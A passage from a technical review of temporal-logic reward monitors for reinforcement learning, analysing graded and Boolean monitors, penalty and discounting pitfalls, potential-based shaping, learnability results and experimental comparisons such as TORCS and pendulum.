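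This works for "always" and "eventually" applied to plain combinations of facts, but the rule for "until" doesn't match its definition. φ U ψ requires φ to hold only before the step at which ψ holds, but "lowest φ so far" also includes that step. This makes no difference for ¬cliff U goal, because no cell is both cliff and goal. But the paper illustrates its construction with ¬a U (a ∧ ◇b), which requires b to be true when a first becomes true or later. With yes-or-no facts, ¬a drops to 0 when a becomes true and its running minimum stays there, so the monitor as printed gives 0 on every run, including runs that satisfy the formula.

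Leaving the current step out of the minimum would fix simple cases but not this one, because ◇b concerns what happens after a, while the register holds the maximum of b since the start.

More generally, no set of registers this small could handle every formula. In the repeated-sequence tasks of De Giacomo and colleagues, a monitor has to remember which of 2ⁿ action sequences have occurred, which takes 2ⁿ bits. A formula whose length grows with n² provides a number of registers that also grows with n². Each register holds a single bit when facts are yes or no, so for large n there are too few. None of the specifications in the paper's twelve test environments uses "until", so its experiments don't depend on the faulty rule.

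### Recovery earns nothing

The cart-pole specification shows how these rewards behave. It has two parts: □balanced with weight 4, and ◇□reach_goal with weight 2. The agent has to keep the pole upright while moving the cart to position 2. The first fact is

balanced = (0.209 − |angle|) / 0.209

with the angle in radians, and 0 if the angle exceeds 0.209 in either direction. An upright pole scores 1. Suppose the pole starts upright and then leans by 0.05, 0.10 and 0.02 radians at the next three steps.

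| Step | Angle | Balanced | Minimum so far | Reward, 4 × minimum | 4 × current value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.761 | 0.761 | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.522 | 0.522 | 2.09 | 2.09 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.904 | 0.522 | 2.09 | 3.62 |

At step 3 the pole is almost upright again, but the reward can't rise again in that episode. The agent now has no direct reason to keep the pole straighter than 0.10 radians, but it should still avoid leaning further because a lean of 0.15 radians would cut the reward to 1.13 for every remaining step.

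A single bad moment therefore lowers the reward for the rest of the episode. If the pole leans by 0.10 at step 10 of a 500-step episode and by 0.02 at all other times, the agent loses about 1.53 at each of 491 steps, roughly 750 in total. Early in training, the agent moves almost at random, so most episodes contain such a moment near the start. The monitor then doesn't reward later progress, much like a Boolean monitor.

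STL monitors have the same weakness. Zhang, An and colleagues (2023), in *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, give the example of a car that must keep its speed below 10. It passes the limit at time 20 and reaches 15 at time 30, when the upper end of the robustness interval falls to −5. The car is back under the limit by time 35 and exceeds it again between times 40 and 45, but the value stays at −5. Their alternative reports how far the current moment is from causing a violation, so it reflects both the recovery and the second violation. They designed it to monitor systems and did not train agents with it.

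A designer can also change the formula to ◇□balanced, which depends only on the latest value and so produces the rewards in the last column of the table. The agent then earns more as soon as the pole straightens, but this reward needs no memory, and so no monitor. A running minimum is also a faithful reading of "always", which concerns the worst moment of a run. However, a good measure of a finished run may guide an agent poorly during the run.

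The other half of the specification depends just as much on hand-written code. The paper defines reach_goal as the cart's position divided by 2 whenever the position is above 0.01. The printed formula has no upper limit, so a cart at position 2.3 scores 1.15, which is higher than the score at the goal and outside the permitted range of 0 to 1.

### When a safety property fails

In Adalat and Belardinelli's method, after the agent violates any safety property, a fixed reward ζ, which is zero or less, replaces the sum of the rewards from all properties. Under the monitoring rewards of De Giacomo and colleagues, the other properties continue to contribute after a violation, so an agent could make up for a dangerous act by doing well on those properties.

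The program treats a formula as a safety property if it contains only facts, negated facts, "and", "or", "next" and "release", an operator from which "always" can be built. This excludes any formula with "until" or "eventually". So □¬cliff counts as a safety property but ¬cliff U goal does not, even though a fall makes both permanently false. A designer who wants the veto to apply to falls has to write □¬cliff as a separate property.

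The appendix defines a graded property as violated when its value equals that of "false", which is 0. A value of 0.01 therefore doesn't trigger the veto, and neither does a fact such as 1/(1 + distance), which approaches 0 without reaching it.

The choice of ζ needs care when each step carries a penalty. Suppose a designer adds a time penalty of −1 per step to □balanced with weight 4, and sets ζ to 0. If the pole once leans by 0.17 radians, the running minimum drops to about 0.19 and the reward for each later step is 4 × 0.19 − 1, or about −0.25. If there is no other reward, the agent would get more by letting the pole fall and receiving 0. The paper's cart-pole specification has no time penalty, but eight of its twelve environments do. Setting ζ below the lowest reward a safe agent can receive removes the incentive to fail.

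### What the agent's state has to contain

A graded monitor keeps its memory in registers, but *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* leaves the registers out of the product process. Each state of that process is a pair ⟨q, s⟩, where q is the machine state and s is the environment state.

Suppose two cart-pole agents are at the same step of an episode, with the same position, speeds and angle, but one let the pole lean by 0.10 radians earlier and the other has never exceeded 0.02. Their machine states are also identical, because labels don't affect how those states change. Both agents now take the same action and end up with the pole at 0.02. The agent that never exceeded 0.02 earns 3.62, and the other earns 2.09. No function of the action and the environment and machine states before and after it can return both numbers, so the reward is not Markov in the product as the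 paper defines it.

The proof that a memoryless policy is enough includes the claim that the reward is Markov on these pairs, but no discussion of the registers. Using triples ⟨q, V, s⟩ instead fixes this. The next register values depend only on the current ones and the latest step, so the rest of the argument then holds.

For □balanced, the repair requires one extra number, which a neural network can take as an input. A learning table is harder to extend because a register can hold any value between 0 and 1. Even when registers hold only yes-or-no values, k of them can have up to 2ᵏ combinations for each environment state, so the learning problem can grow exponentially while the monitor's description grows linearly.

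Some specifications avoid this problem. The specification ◇□reach_goal depends only on the latest value, so no information about the past is missing. If the goal is yes-or-no and reaching it ends the episode, the register for ◇goal is 0 at every step where the agent still has to act.

Time can sometimes take the place of this memory. Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, first construct a "tube", a region of the state space that moves as time passes. They choose it so that any run that stays inside satisfies the STL formula. In the simplest version the tube is a ball with centre c(t) and radius r(t), and the reward at time t is

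k (r(t) − ‖x − c(t)‖)

where x is the system's state and k is a positive constant. The reward is positive inside the tube, highest at its centre and negative outside. The agent needs only its current state and the time, and it earns more as soon as it moves back towards the centre. In exchange, the tube fixes in advance roughly where the agent should be at each moment. If the task is to visit A or B and the tube leads to A, an agent that goes to B loses reward for a run that satisfies the formula.

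### Reward machines for signal temporal logic

Two papers from 2026 combine STL with reward machines, whose state the agent can observe. One, *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026), uses STL to decide when the machine changes state. A transition can occur when the lower end of a formula's robustness interval reaches a threshold, or when the upper end falls to a threshold. The rewards are still fixed numbers attached to transitions.

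For these triggers they recommend formulas that cover a short time. In a highway driving task, one trigger is □[0,10] danger, meaning that a car in front has been too close for ten steps. Its robustness is known soon, so the designer can add it to what the agent observes. Properties that span about a hundred steps, such as eventually keeping up a high speed, are used only to evaluate the agent, because their values partway through an episode are poor predictors of the final result.

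In the cart-pole version of Gómez Ruiz and colleagues, the cart has to visit region A on the left and then stay in region B on the right. Each step earns 1 at first, 2 once the cart has been to A, and 10 while it is in B after that. Some agents learned to stop at A and collect 2 per step. The researchers added a second machine that ends the episode when this formula becomes true:

◇[100,200] □[0,300] (x < 0)

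The formula describes a cart that stays on the left for 300 steps, starting somewhere between steps 100 and 200. Of ten training runs without the second machine, some ended with total rewards of around 800. With it, all ten reached about 3,000, even though a stuck agent loses only about 200 points. The loss is small because the formula cannot become true before step 400 of a 500-step episode. The designers had to know about the bad habit before they could write a formula for it.

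They also tested a grid task in which the agent picks up a key and then opens a door. On a 12 × 12 grid, agents trained with the reward machine averaged 0.98 out of a possible 1, against 0.20 for agents trained on the environment's own reward, which arrives only when the door opens. Each average covers five training runs, so the 0.20 could reflect one success in five. However, the agent either has the key or doesn't, so the improvement comes from dividing the task into stages, which an ordinary reward machine could also do.

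Bozkurt and colleagues translate the STL formula, including its time limits, into a reward machine. In their example, the agent must eventually reach the region between positions 3 and 5 and, whenever it leaves afterwards, return within 1 time unit. The machine starts a new clock for each departure and keeps the clocks in a list. The agent observes the list, so the reward is Markov.

The monitor grades how well a property is met by assuming that position measurements are noisy. At position 3.1, just inside the region, it treats the agent as inside with probability 0.6 and outside with probability 0.4. It splits the 0.4 equally between checking that the agent returns in time and checking for later departures. The reward is 0.1 times the total probability that counts as meeting the property.

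| Step | Position | Probability of being inside | Watching for departures | Return pending | Returned in time | Too late | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

At step 4 the agent is well inside the region. One clock reads 0.3, which is within the limit, so its share of 0.2 is restored and the reward rises. Another reads 1.2, which is past the limit, so its share of 0.1 is permanently lost. Unlike a running minimum, this scheme rewards the agent for recovering before the deadline.

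The list can grow without limit, because every departure may need its own clock. Bozkurt and colleagues cap it at 50 entries in their experiments and treat a longer list as a failure.

The experiments covered five simulated control tasks, with five training runs each. The comparison agents received STL robustness as their reward, and either a window of 5, 50 or 500 past values or a neural network with its own memory. One task was to visit two regions in order while staying within safe limits. The new method soon satisfied this specification in every evaluation run, and the comparison agents came close in one of the five environments. A harder version also required the agent to return to the centre within 30 steps of visiting either region. The comparison agents then did much worse, while the new method still succeeded in all or nearly all runs. Since the two groups differed in both reward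 and memory, the result doesn't separate their effects.

Bozkurt and colleagues also ran their method with yes-or-no transitions, which makes the effect of grading easier to isolate. The success rates hardly changed, but the graded version generally satisfied the specification by a wider margin.

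## What an agent that maximises monitor rewards is guaranteed to do

In one simple setup, the policy with the highest expected return is also the one most likely to satisfy the property. Every episode lasts a fixed number of steps, and the only reward comes at the last step, when the monitor gives 1 if the trace satisfies the property and 0 if it doesn't. Without discounting, a policy's expected return equals its probability of satisfying the property, so a policy that succeeds in 83% of episodes has an expected return of 0.83. The best policy may still fail often if the environment makes the property hard to satisfy, and training may not find that policy.

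Most of the monitors described so far do not follow this arrangement, because a single number at the end of a long episode gives the agent little to learn from. They add a penalty for each step, other penalties, rewards for progress and discounting, any of which can give a less reliable policy more reward than a more reliable one.

### A penalty sets a price

Suppose an agent on the cliff grid can take a shortcut that saves three steps, at −1 each, but carries a 1% risk of a fall. A fall brings a single penalty of 100 and changes nothing else. The shortcut avoids 3 in step penalties and adds an expected fall penalty of 0.01 × 100 = 1, so the agent gains 2 on average by taking it. Over 1,000 episodes it would fall about ten times. The agent would still get more expected reward by using the shortcut, even though the monitor would detect every fall correctly.

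A risk p of a penalty F is worth taking to save k whenever pF < k. With k = 3, deterring the 1% risk takes a penalty above 300, and deterring a 0.1% risk takes one above 3,000. No single penalty is enough for every environment. For any given finite environment, a large enough penalty will make the agent prioritise satisfying the property, but how large depends on transition probabilities that are unknown before training.

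Simply choosing an enormous penalty can make the agent avoid the task altogether. Suppose an episode lasts at most 200 steps and even the best route to the goal carries a 1% risk of a fall. With a penalty of 30,000, that route loses 300 on average from falls, while standing still for the whole episode loses only 200, so the agent maximises its reward by never setting out.

Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, treat safe learning as a different problem, in which the agent must find an optimal policy that also satisfies the specification. In their version of Pac-Man, the agent earns +100 for collecting the food and −1 otherwise, and avoiding the ghost is a separate requirement that no amount of food can offset. Blocking dangerous actions keeps this requirement separate, whereas a penalty for touching the ghost would make it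 one more term in the sum of rewards.

### Payments for progress

A designer who wants to give the agent more feedback may pay for partial progress. If the agent can collect such a payment repeatedly, it may do better by never finishing. With a discount factor of 0.9, a cycle that pays +1 per step is worth

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

so it beats a finish that pays 5 and ends the episode. Raising the final reward above 10 fixes this case, but with a discount factor of 0.99 the same cycle is worth 100.

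This has happened in practice. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), cite a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm on a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the agent for driving towards a goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Graded monitors can create the same incentive without a cycle. Under the method in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, the monitor for "eventually reach the goal" gives a reward equal to its current value at every step. Suppose the designer grades the goal by distance, and the agent stands where the value is 0.8. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying there forever yields a return of 8. If stepping onto the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, the agent maximises its return by staying put. Adding a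 time penalty of −1 per step makes finishing the better choice, because staying then yields −2 and finishing yields 0.

### Shaping with a potential

Potential-based shaping is a way to pay for progress without changing which policy is best. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), a number that is higher for states closer to success. Each step from s to s′ then earns, on top of the original reward, the shaping reward

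F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose place Y is nearer the goal than place X, with Φ(X) = 0, Φ(Y) = 1 and γ = 0.9. Moving from X to Y earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Moving back one step later earns 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, which is worth −0.9 after discounting. The round trip therefore earns exactly 0, however often the agent repeats it.

Over any run of T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), because every potential in between is added once and subtracted once. If the final state has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which the agent can't influence.

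Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping of this form never changes the set of optimal policies. The proof uses Q*(s, a), the best expected return after taking action a in state s. Subtracting Φ(s) from Q*(s, a) gives a function that satisfies the equations for the best returns in the shaped problem. All actions in a state therefore lose the same amount, so their order stays the same. As Klassen points out, the argument works for any policy, so near-optimal policies remain near-optimal. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that a shaping reward without this form will, for some transition probabilities and original rewards, make the agent learn a policy that is not optimal for the original task.

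The theorem applies to monitors because the product process is an ordinary Markov decision process. The potential can depend on the monitor state as well as the environment state, provided the agent observes both. One of the original experiments did something similar on a grid where the agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order and then go to a goal. The state recorded the number n of flags collected, and the potential was

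Φ = −((5 − n − 0.5) / 5) × t

where t was an estimate of the number of steps needed to reach the goal. For a given t, each flag raises the potential by t/5, and the agent can't collect that increase twice.

Shaping also has drawbacks. It preserves the original optimum even when that optimum is bad, so if the risky shortcut is optimal under the original rewards, it is still optimal under the shaped ones. The designer also has to supply the potential. The ideal potential is the best achievable return from each state, which would make learning easy, but a designer who knew those values would already have solved the problem.

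The potential has to be 0 when an episode ends, which is easy to get wrong. If the program leaves Φ(Y) = 1 when time runs out, an agent at Y keeps the extra reward it received for being near the goal. Setting the potential to 0 subtracts that reward at the last step.

Finally, potential-based shaping helps only temporarily. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no shaping rewards but starts with the potential added to its estimates. For a learner with a table of estimates, shaping therefore amounts to a better first guess. A neural network has no table to fill in, so shaping rewards are often easier to use.

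### Sooner or surer

Discounting makes later successes worth less. Suppose the monitor gives a reward of 1 when the agent satisfies the property, after which the episode ends, and the discount factor is 0.9. A careful policy that always succeeds at step 10 has an expected return of 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39. A hasty policy that succeeds at step 2 half the time and otherwise never succeeds has an expected return of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. An agent that maximises expected return therefore prefers the hasty policy, even though it is less likely to satisfy the property.

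With a discount factor of 0.99, the careful policy has the higher value, 0.91 compared with 0.50. But even at 0.99, a delay of 69 steps halves the value of a success, so the same problem arises in longer tasks. Discounting also shrinks penalties. At a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty of 100 at step 100 counts as only 0.003 at the start.

Monitors that repeat a reward after a permanent verdict can make an agent favour a faster but less reliable policy, even without discounting. In a 20-step episode, a policy that always succeeds at step 15 receives +1 six times, for a total of 6. A policy that succeeds at step 5 half the time, and otherwise earns nothing, receives +1 sixteen times when it succeeds and averages 8.

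Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no choice of rewards removes the problem in general. Without knowing the transition probabilities, one cannot translate "eventually reach the goal" into a reward machine and a discount factor that guarantee that every policy with the highest return also has the highest chance of reaching the goal.

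The counterexample has a start state with two actions, one leading to the goal and the other to a waiting room. In the first version, the direct action always works and the waiting room has no exit, so a correct reward machine must give the direct action a higher return, by some margin. In the second version, the probabilities are slightly different. The direct action occasionally fails for good, and an agent in the waiting room has a tiny chance of reaching the goal at each step. Waiting now succeeds with certainty, but usually so late that discounting leaves the returns almost unchanged. The direct action therefore still has the higher return, even though waiting is more reliable.

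The proof doesn't rely on the machine being finite, so a monitor with unlimited memory would fail too. A similar argument applies to safety properties such as "never touch the cliff". The result assumes that runs can go on forever and that the designer fixes the rewards and discount factor before knowing the probabilities. Alur and colleagues describe methods that work for any discount factor close enough to 1, but how close it must be depends on those probabilities.

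### Properties that no finite trace settles

Some properties of infinite runs are not monitorable, however the rewards are defined. A property is monitorable if, after every finite trace, at least one continuation would lead to a permanent verdict. "Return to the charger infinitely often", or □◇charger, fails this test because its verdict always stays temporary. A robot that has visited its charger a thousand times may never go back, and one that has never been there may start visiting regularly.

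Monitorability does not guarantee a permanent verdict on every run. For example, □¬cliff is monitorable because a fall would settle it, but if the agent never falls, the monitor never reaches a permanent verdict. A stricter condition is that the property be finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps is enough to settle it on every run.

| Property on infinite runs | Can a finite trace prove it true? | Can a finite trace prove it false? | Monitorable | Finitary |
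|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ∧ ○A (A now and at the next step) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| ◇goal | yes | no | yes | no |
| □¬cliff | no | yes | yes | no |
| □◇charger | no | no | no | no |

A monitor for □◇charger can still pay for each visit, but the agent then has a reason to visit often, whereas the property only requires that the visits never stop. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, give an example with two actions. Action A leads with certainty to a loop that visits the required state every second step. Action B leads with probability α to a loop that visits it at every step, and otherwise to a dead end. With a reward of 1 per visit, the returns are

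A: 1 / (1 − γ²)  B: α / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.6, A is worth about 5.3 and B is worth 6, so the agent should choose B and fail 40% of the time. B is worth more whenever α > 1/(1 + γ). (The paper gives the threshold as 1/2 for every discount factor, but its formula reaches 1/2 only as γ approaches 1.) A higher discount factor makes the problem worse here, because the agent then prefers B at lower success rates.

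An agent can instead maximise the limit average, the long-run average reward per step, without discounting. This works for reaching a goal, because a machine that gives a reward of 1 at every step after the first arrival gives a successful run an average of 1 and an unsuccessful run an average of 0. Alur and colleagues proved that it also works for safety properties, but that no reward machine that reads only labels works in every environment for the property of visiting a goal infinitely often. A run whose visits become ever rarer can still satisfy this property, yet its average can be as low as that of a run with no visits.

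*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that a machine that also reads the environment's states can do better, for every property in linear temporal logic, which earlier work had left open. The machine records which transitions the agent has made. Once the record contains a set of states where the agent could stay forever and satisfy the property, the machine selects one action for each of those states and gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent takes those actions. If the agent deviates, the rewards stop until it discovers a new transition. The frequency of visits therefore no longer matters. But a record of which of n transitions have occurred has 2ⁿ possible values, so the machine can be enormous.

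### What finitely many samples can teach

A reward that identifies the right policy is not much use if the agent can't learn that policy in a reasonable time. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, asked which properties allow a "probably approximately correct" guarantee. Under this guarantee, the learner must produce, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose chance of satisfying the property is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples the learner needs may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. The guarantee must hold in every finite environment, whatever its transition probabilities.

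An algorithm with this guarantee exists for a property if and only if the property is finitary. No such algorithm exists for ◇goal, □¬cliff or □◇charger, because none of them is finitary.

The reason is visible in an environment with three states. The agent starts in one of them and has two actions. One action leads to the goal with probability p and the other leads to a trap with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays where it is. Always choosing the right action eventually reaches the goal with certainty, but the agent doesn't know which action that is, and it learns nothing until it leaves the start state. The proof gives a minimum number of samples:

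N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, this is 161 samples if p is 0.01 and about 16,000 if p is 0.0001. The environment has three states in both cases, so no bound based on the number of states can cover every p. Yang and colleagues construct a similar pair of environments for any other property that isn't finitary. They also ran existing algorithms on the three-state example with p between 0.1 and 0.001, and the number of samples needed for a 90% success rate kept rising as p fell.

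Alur and co-authors independently proved a similar result for safety properties. Safety properties are fragile because a tiny change in a probability can determine whether an agent violates them. If an action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a violation, an agent that repeats it forever is certain to violate the property eventually. Yet a million trials of that action have a 37% chance of showing no violation.

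### Finite episodes and other replies

The easiest way to address this is to limit episode length. "Reach the goal within 200 steps" is finitary, and tiny probabilities matter less. In the three-state example with p = 0.0001, even the best policy reaches the goal within 100 steps only about 1% of the time, so an agent that guesses wrong loses at most one percentage point. Likewise, the one-in-a-million action causes a violation in only about one in a thousand episodes of 1,000 steps.

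Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, use a fixed horizon and an undiscounted reward for the whole run. When that reward is 1 for satisfying the specification and 0 otherwise, maximising its expected value maximises the probability of success. They also allow a reward that counts how many times the agent completes the task. This reward can favour an agent that succeeds less often. An agent that completes the task ten times with probability 0.2, and otherwise never, earns an average reward of 2, while an agent that always completes it once earns 1.

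If the monitor gives reward only at a fixed last step, discounting doesn't change the ranking of policies, because it scales every success by the same factor. The agent may still need to observe how much time is left, because a risk that is foolish early on can be its only chance of success near the end. Events after the time limit also don't affect the reward, so an agent trained to balance a pole for 500 steps loses nothing if the pole falls at step 501.

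Another reply is to build discounting into the logic. Yang and colleagues point to a proposal by Littman and others for a discounted form of temporal logic. For example, "eventually" might expire with a probability of 1% at each step, so that reaching the goal after 69 steps counts about half as much as reaching it at once. Such a property is easier to learn because the distant future hardly affects its value. It also includes an explicit preference for early success, which suits some tasks but makes the property different from the original. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) reviews several related methods that add adjustable parameters to a formula, and finds that they match the original only in a limit that no actual parameter setting reaches.

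Voloshin and colleagues propose eventual discounting, which applies the discount factor only at steps where the agent is in an accepting state of the automaton. The time between visits then costs nothing. In their two-action example with γ = 0.9, A is now worth 10 and B is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the agent should choose the reliable action. They prove that the resulting policy's chance of satisfying the property falls short of the best possible by at most

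2 log(1/γ) × m

where m is the largest average number of accepting visits that any policy makes on runs that eventually fail. For ◇goal, failing runs make no such visits, so m is 0 and the method is exact. If m is 5 and γ is 0.99, the shortfall is at most about 10 percentage points.

For □¬cliff, every step before a fall is an accepting visit, so eventual discounting becomes ordinary discounting. With γ = 0.99, an agent that always falls after 50 safe steps collects 39.5 out of a possible 100. An agent that has a 30% chance of staying safe forever and otherwise falls immediately averages only 30. The bound still holds, but m is too large for it to be useful.

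### Which assumptions hold in training

A typical monitor experiment has finite episodes, unknown transition probabilities, a discount factor below 1 and, except on small grids, a neural network. Some of the negative results do not apply to this set-up, but it also fails to meet the conditions of several positive ones.

| Result | Main assumptions | Does typical training meet them? |
|---|---|---|
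| Potential-based shaping keeps the best policy | Potential depends only on what the agent observes and is 0 at the end | Yes, if the designer takes care |
| No discounted reward works for reaching or safety in every environment | Infinite runs; rewards and discount factor fixed without knowing the probabilities | Partly: episodes are finite, but the rest holds |
| Only finitary properties have a sample guarantee | Infinite runs; guarantee must cover every finite environment | A time limit makes the property finitary, but the positive half needs a finite set of states |
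| Limit-average rewards can express every temporal logic property | Finite, fully observed environment; infinite runs | Rarely |
| Eventual discounting comes close to the best chance of success | Failing runs make few accepting visits; infinite runs | Only for some properties, mostly in small environments |

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* also proves that an agent can learn the best policy for any temporal logic property "in the limit". In round k, the algorithm solves a discounted problem with a discount factor of 1 − 1/k, and it solves each problem more accurately than the last. From some round onwards, every policy it produces is optimal, but there is no way to tell when it has reached that round.

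The optimality theorem in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* covers only how much memory the agent needs. It doesn't show that the policy with the highest discounted return is the most likely to satisfy the specification.

When no theorem applies, a designer can run the trained policy and count the monitor's final verdicts. If 1,000 independent episodes contain no violation, the violation rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, as long as later episodes come from the same environment. Voloshin and colleagues judged their agents in continuous environments less formally, by looking at the paths the agents took, and said that finding the exact probability of satisfaction there is an open problem.

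## Experiments comparing monitor rewards with hand-written rewards

Several groups have trained agents with both kinds of reward in the same simulator and compared the results. In an early comparison, Li, Belta and Vasile (2016) found that agents rewarded by the robustness of a temporal logic formula learned better policies, and learned them faster, than agents with heuristic rewards. Later papers describe their rewards in enough detail to check what causes such differences.

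### A racing car with a verified reward

*MoVEMo* (Mallozzi, Pardo and colleagues, 2018) checks a reward for mistakes before an agent is trained with it. The designer draws a timed automaton (a finite-state machine with clocks) for each goal and attaches a reward formula to each of its states. The model checker Uppaal then tests whether the reward has the properties the designer wants for every combination of sensor values in a simplified model of the environment. If a property fails, Uppaal shows a counterexample. Once all the properties hold, a program translates the automata into a runtime monitor, which observes the agent during training and sends it the rewards.

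One experiment used TORCS, a car racing simulator in which the agent steers, accelerates and brakes. The reward model had six automata with 21 states in total. It rewarded the car for staying in the middle of the road and for driving at 100 km/h on straights and more slowly before bends. It penalised damage, getting stuck and coming too close to other cars.

The paper gives two of the properties that Uppaal verified, and neither formula matches its English description. According to the first description, the speed reward on a straight road should be negative whenever the car is more than 10 km/h from its target speed. The formula checks only whether the target speed minus the car's speed is above 10, so it misses cars that are going too fast, such as one doing 150 km/h.

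The second description says that the overall reward should be positive when an undamaged car is in the centre of a straight road and within 10 km/h of the target. The formula requires both

speed error < 10 and target speed − speed > 10

The paper doesn't define the speed error. If it is the absolute difference between the speed and the target, no car can meet both conditions, so the property is true of any reward function, even one that is always negative. If it is the speed minus the target, a slow car can meet both conditions, but the formula then requires a positive reward for driving too slowly. The extra condition appears word for word in the first property and may have been copied from there by mistake. A further query to check whether both conditions can hold at once would have exposed the problem.

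Mallozzi and colleagues report that verification helped them fix mistakes in their reward, but they don't say which mistakes or how many. The verification covers only the reward, so it can't show how the trained agent will drive.

For comparison, they trained the same learning algorithm with a hand-written reward from an existing project:

V cos θ − V sin θ − V |d|

Here V is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the distance from the middle of the road. Each repetition lasted until the agent had learned to drive and completed 20 laps. The table gives averages over 100 repetitions.

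| | Hand-written, no opponents | Monitor, no opponents | Hand-written, opponents | Monitor, opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours to 20 laps | 3.4 | 2.1 | 13.1 | 12.0 |
| Episodes | 302.8 | 146.2 | 1,312.7 | 925.7 |
| Share of time in the centre | 60.9% | 83.6% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Share of time stuck | 5.3% | 4.6% | 29.7% | 37.2% |

On an empty track, the monitor cut training time by 38% and the number of episodes by half compared with the hand-written reward. With opponents, it cut training time by only 8%, and the car got stuck more often. Unlike the hand-written reward, which does not account for other cars, the monitor checks for them on all four sides and penalises getting stuck, but these extra rules did not have the intended effect. Mallozzi and colleagues acknowledge that their reward for racing against others needs more work.

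The two rewards differ in much more than the use of a monitor. The monitor's reward also depends on damage, bends ahead and the previous steering action. The tasks differ too, because the hand-written reward keeps rising with speed while the monitor's target is 100 km/h, and a slower car is probably easier to keep on the road. The researchers also scored both agents partly by the monitor's own categories, since "centre" and "stuck" are states of the monitor.

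A programmer could have put the same driving knowledge into ordinary reward code. The experiment therefore suggests that a more detailed reward can speed up learning, but it doesn't show whether the monitor helped in any way other than by adding that detail.

### Four rewards for one pendulum

STLGym makes this kind of comparison easier because it replaces the reward of a standard environment and leaves the rest unchanged. *Training Agents to Satisfy Timed and Untimed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hamilton, Robinette and Johnson, 2022) introduced the tool, which uses the robustness of an STL formula as the reward. The agent receives this reward at every step in the dense setting and only at the end of the episode in the sparse setting. In the tool's documentation, *stl-gym*, nphamilton recommends the dense setting for learning and the sparse one for judging whether an agent satisfied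 the specification. Hamilton and colleagues say that agents trained with STLGym satisfy specifications better than agents trained by traditional approaches.

RMLGym, the tool described earlier that assigns a fixed number to each verdict, took its inspiration from STLGym. Unniyankal and colleagues compared the two on a pendulum that the agent has to swing upright and hold there. They trained agents with four rewards, where θ is the angle from vertical in radians, ω is the angular speed and τ is the torque the agent applies:

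| Reward | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Hand-written | −(θ² + 0.1ω² + 0.001τ²) at every step |
| STL, dense | robustness of ◇□(\|θ\| ≤ 0.5) at every step |
| STL, sparse | the same robustness, at the end of the episode only |
| RML monitor | +1 if \|θ\| ≤ 0.5, otherwise −1, at every step |

None of these rewards needs memory (the robustness of the run so far is 0.5 − |θ|), so the experiment can't test how well monitors reward behaviour that depends on the past. Unniyankal and colleagues list such problems as future work.

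Each agent trained for 400,000 steps, in episodes of 200 steps, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for training neural network policies. The sparse reward did worst, and the other three performed similarly. Agents trained with the monitor or the dense STL reward reached an average return of about 130 before step 250,000, while those trained with the hand-written reward needed about 300,000 steps. On the monitor's scale, a return of 130 means the pendulum was within the limits for 165 of the 200 steps and outside them for 35 (165 − 35 = 130).

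The monitor reward's small lead is on a measure that favours it. The hand-written reward also penalises speed and torque, so an agent trained with it has reason to give up some time within the limits to reduce them. The paper also doesn't report how many training runs each curve is based on, so the lead could be due to chance.

Changing the learning algorithm made far more difference than changing the reward. With the monitor's reward, PPO took more than 250,000 steps to reach a return of 120 to 140, while TD3 and SAC reached 150 in under 20,000. Unniyankal and colleagues did not test TD3 or SAC with the other rewards, so this experiment does not show whether the monitor's reward would still outperform the hand-written one with a better algorithm.

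The paper reports results for one environment and compares the monitor with the baseline under one algorithm, although its conclusion claims consistent success across "various RL algorithms and environments", often above the baseline.

### Twelve environments and a hidden measure

*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* makes the broadest of these comparisons, testing hand-written rewards, Boolean monitors and graded monitors in twelve environments. The six grid tasks used tabular Q-learning, with 500 runs of 2,000 episodes each. The other six, which involve simulated physics, used PPO with ten runs each.

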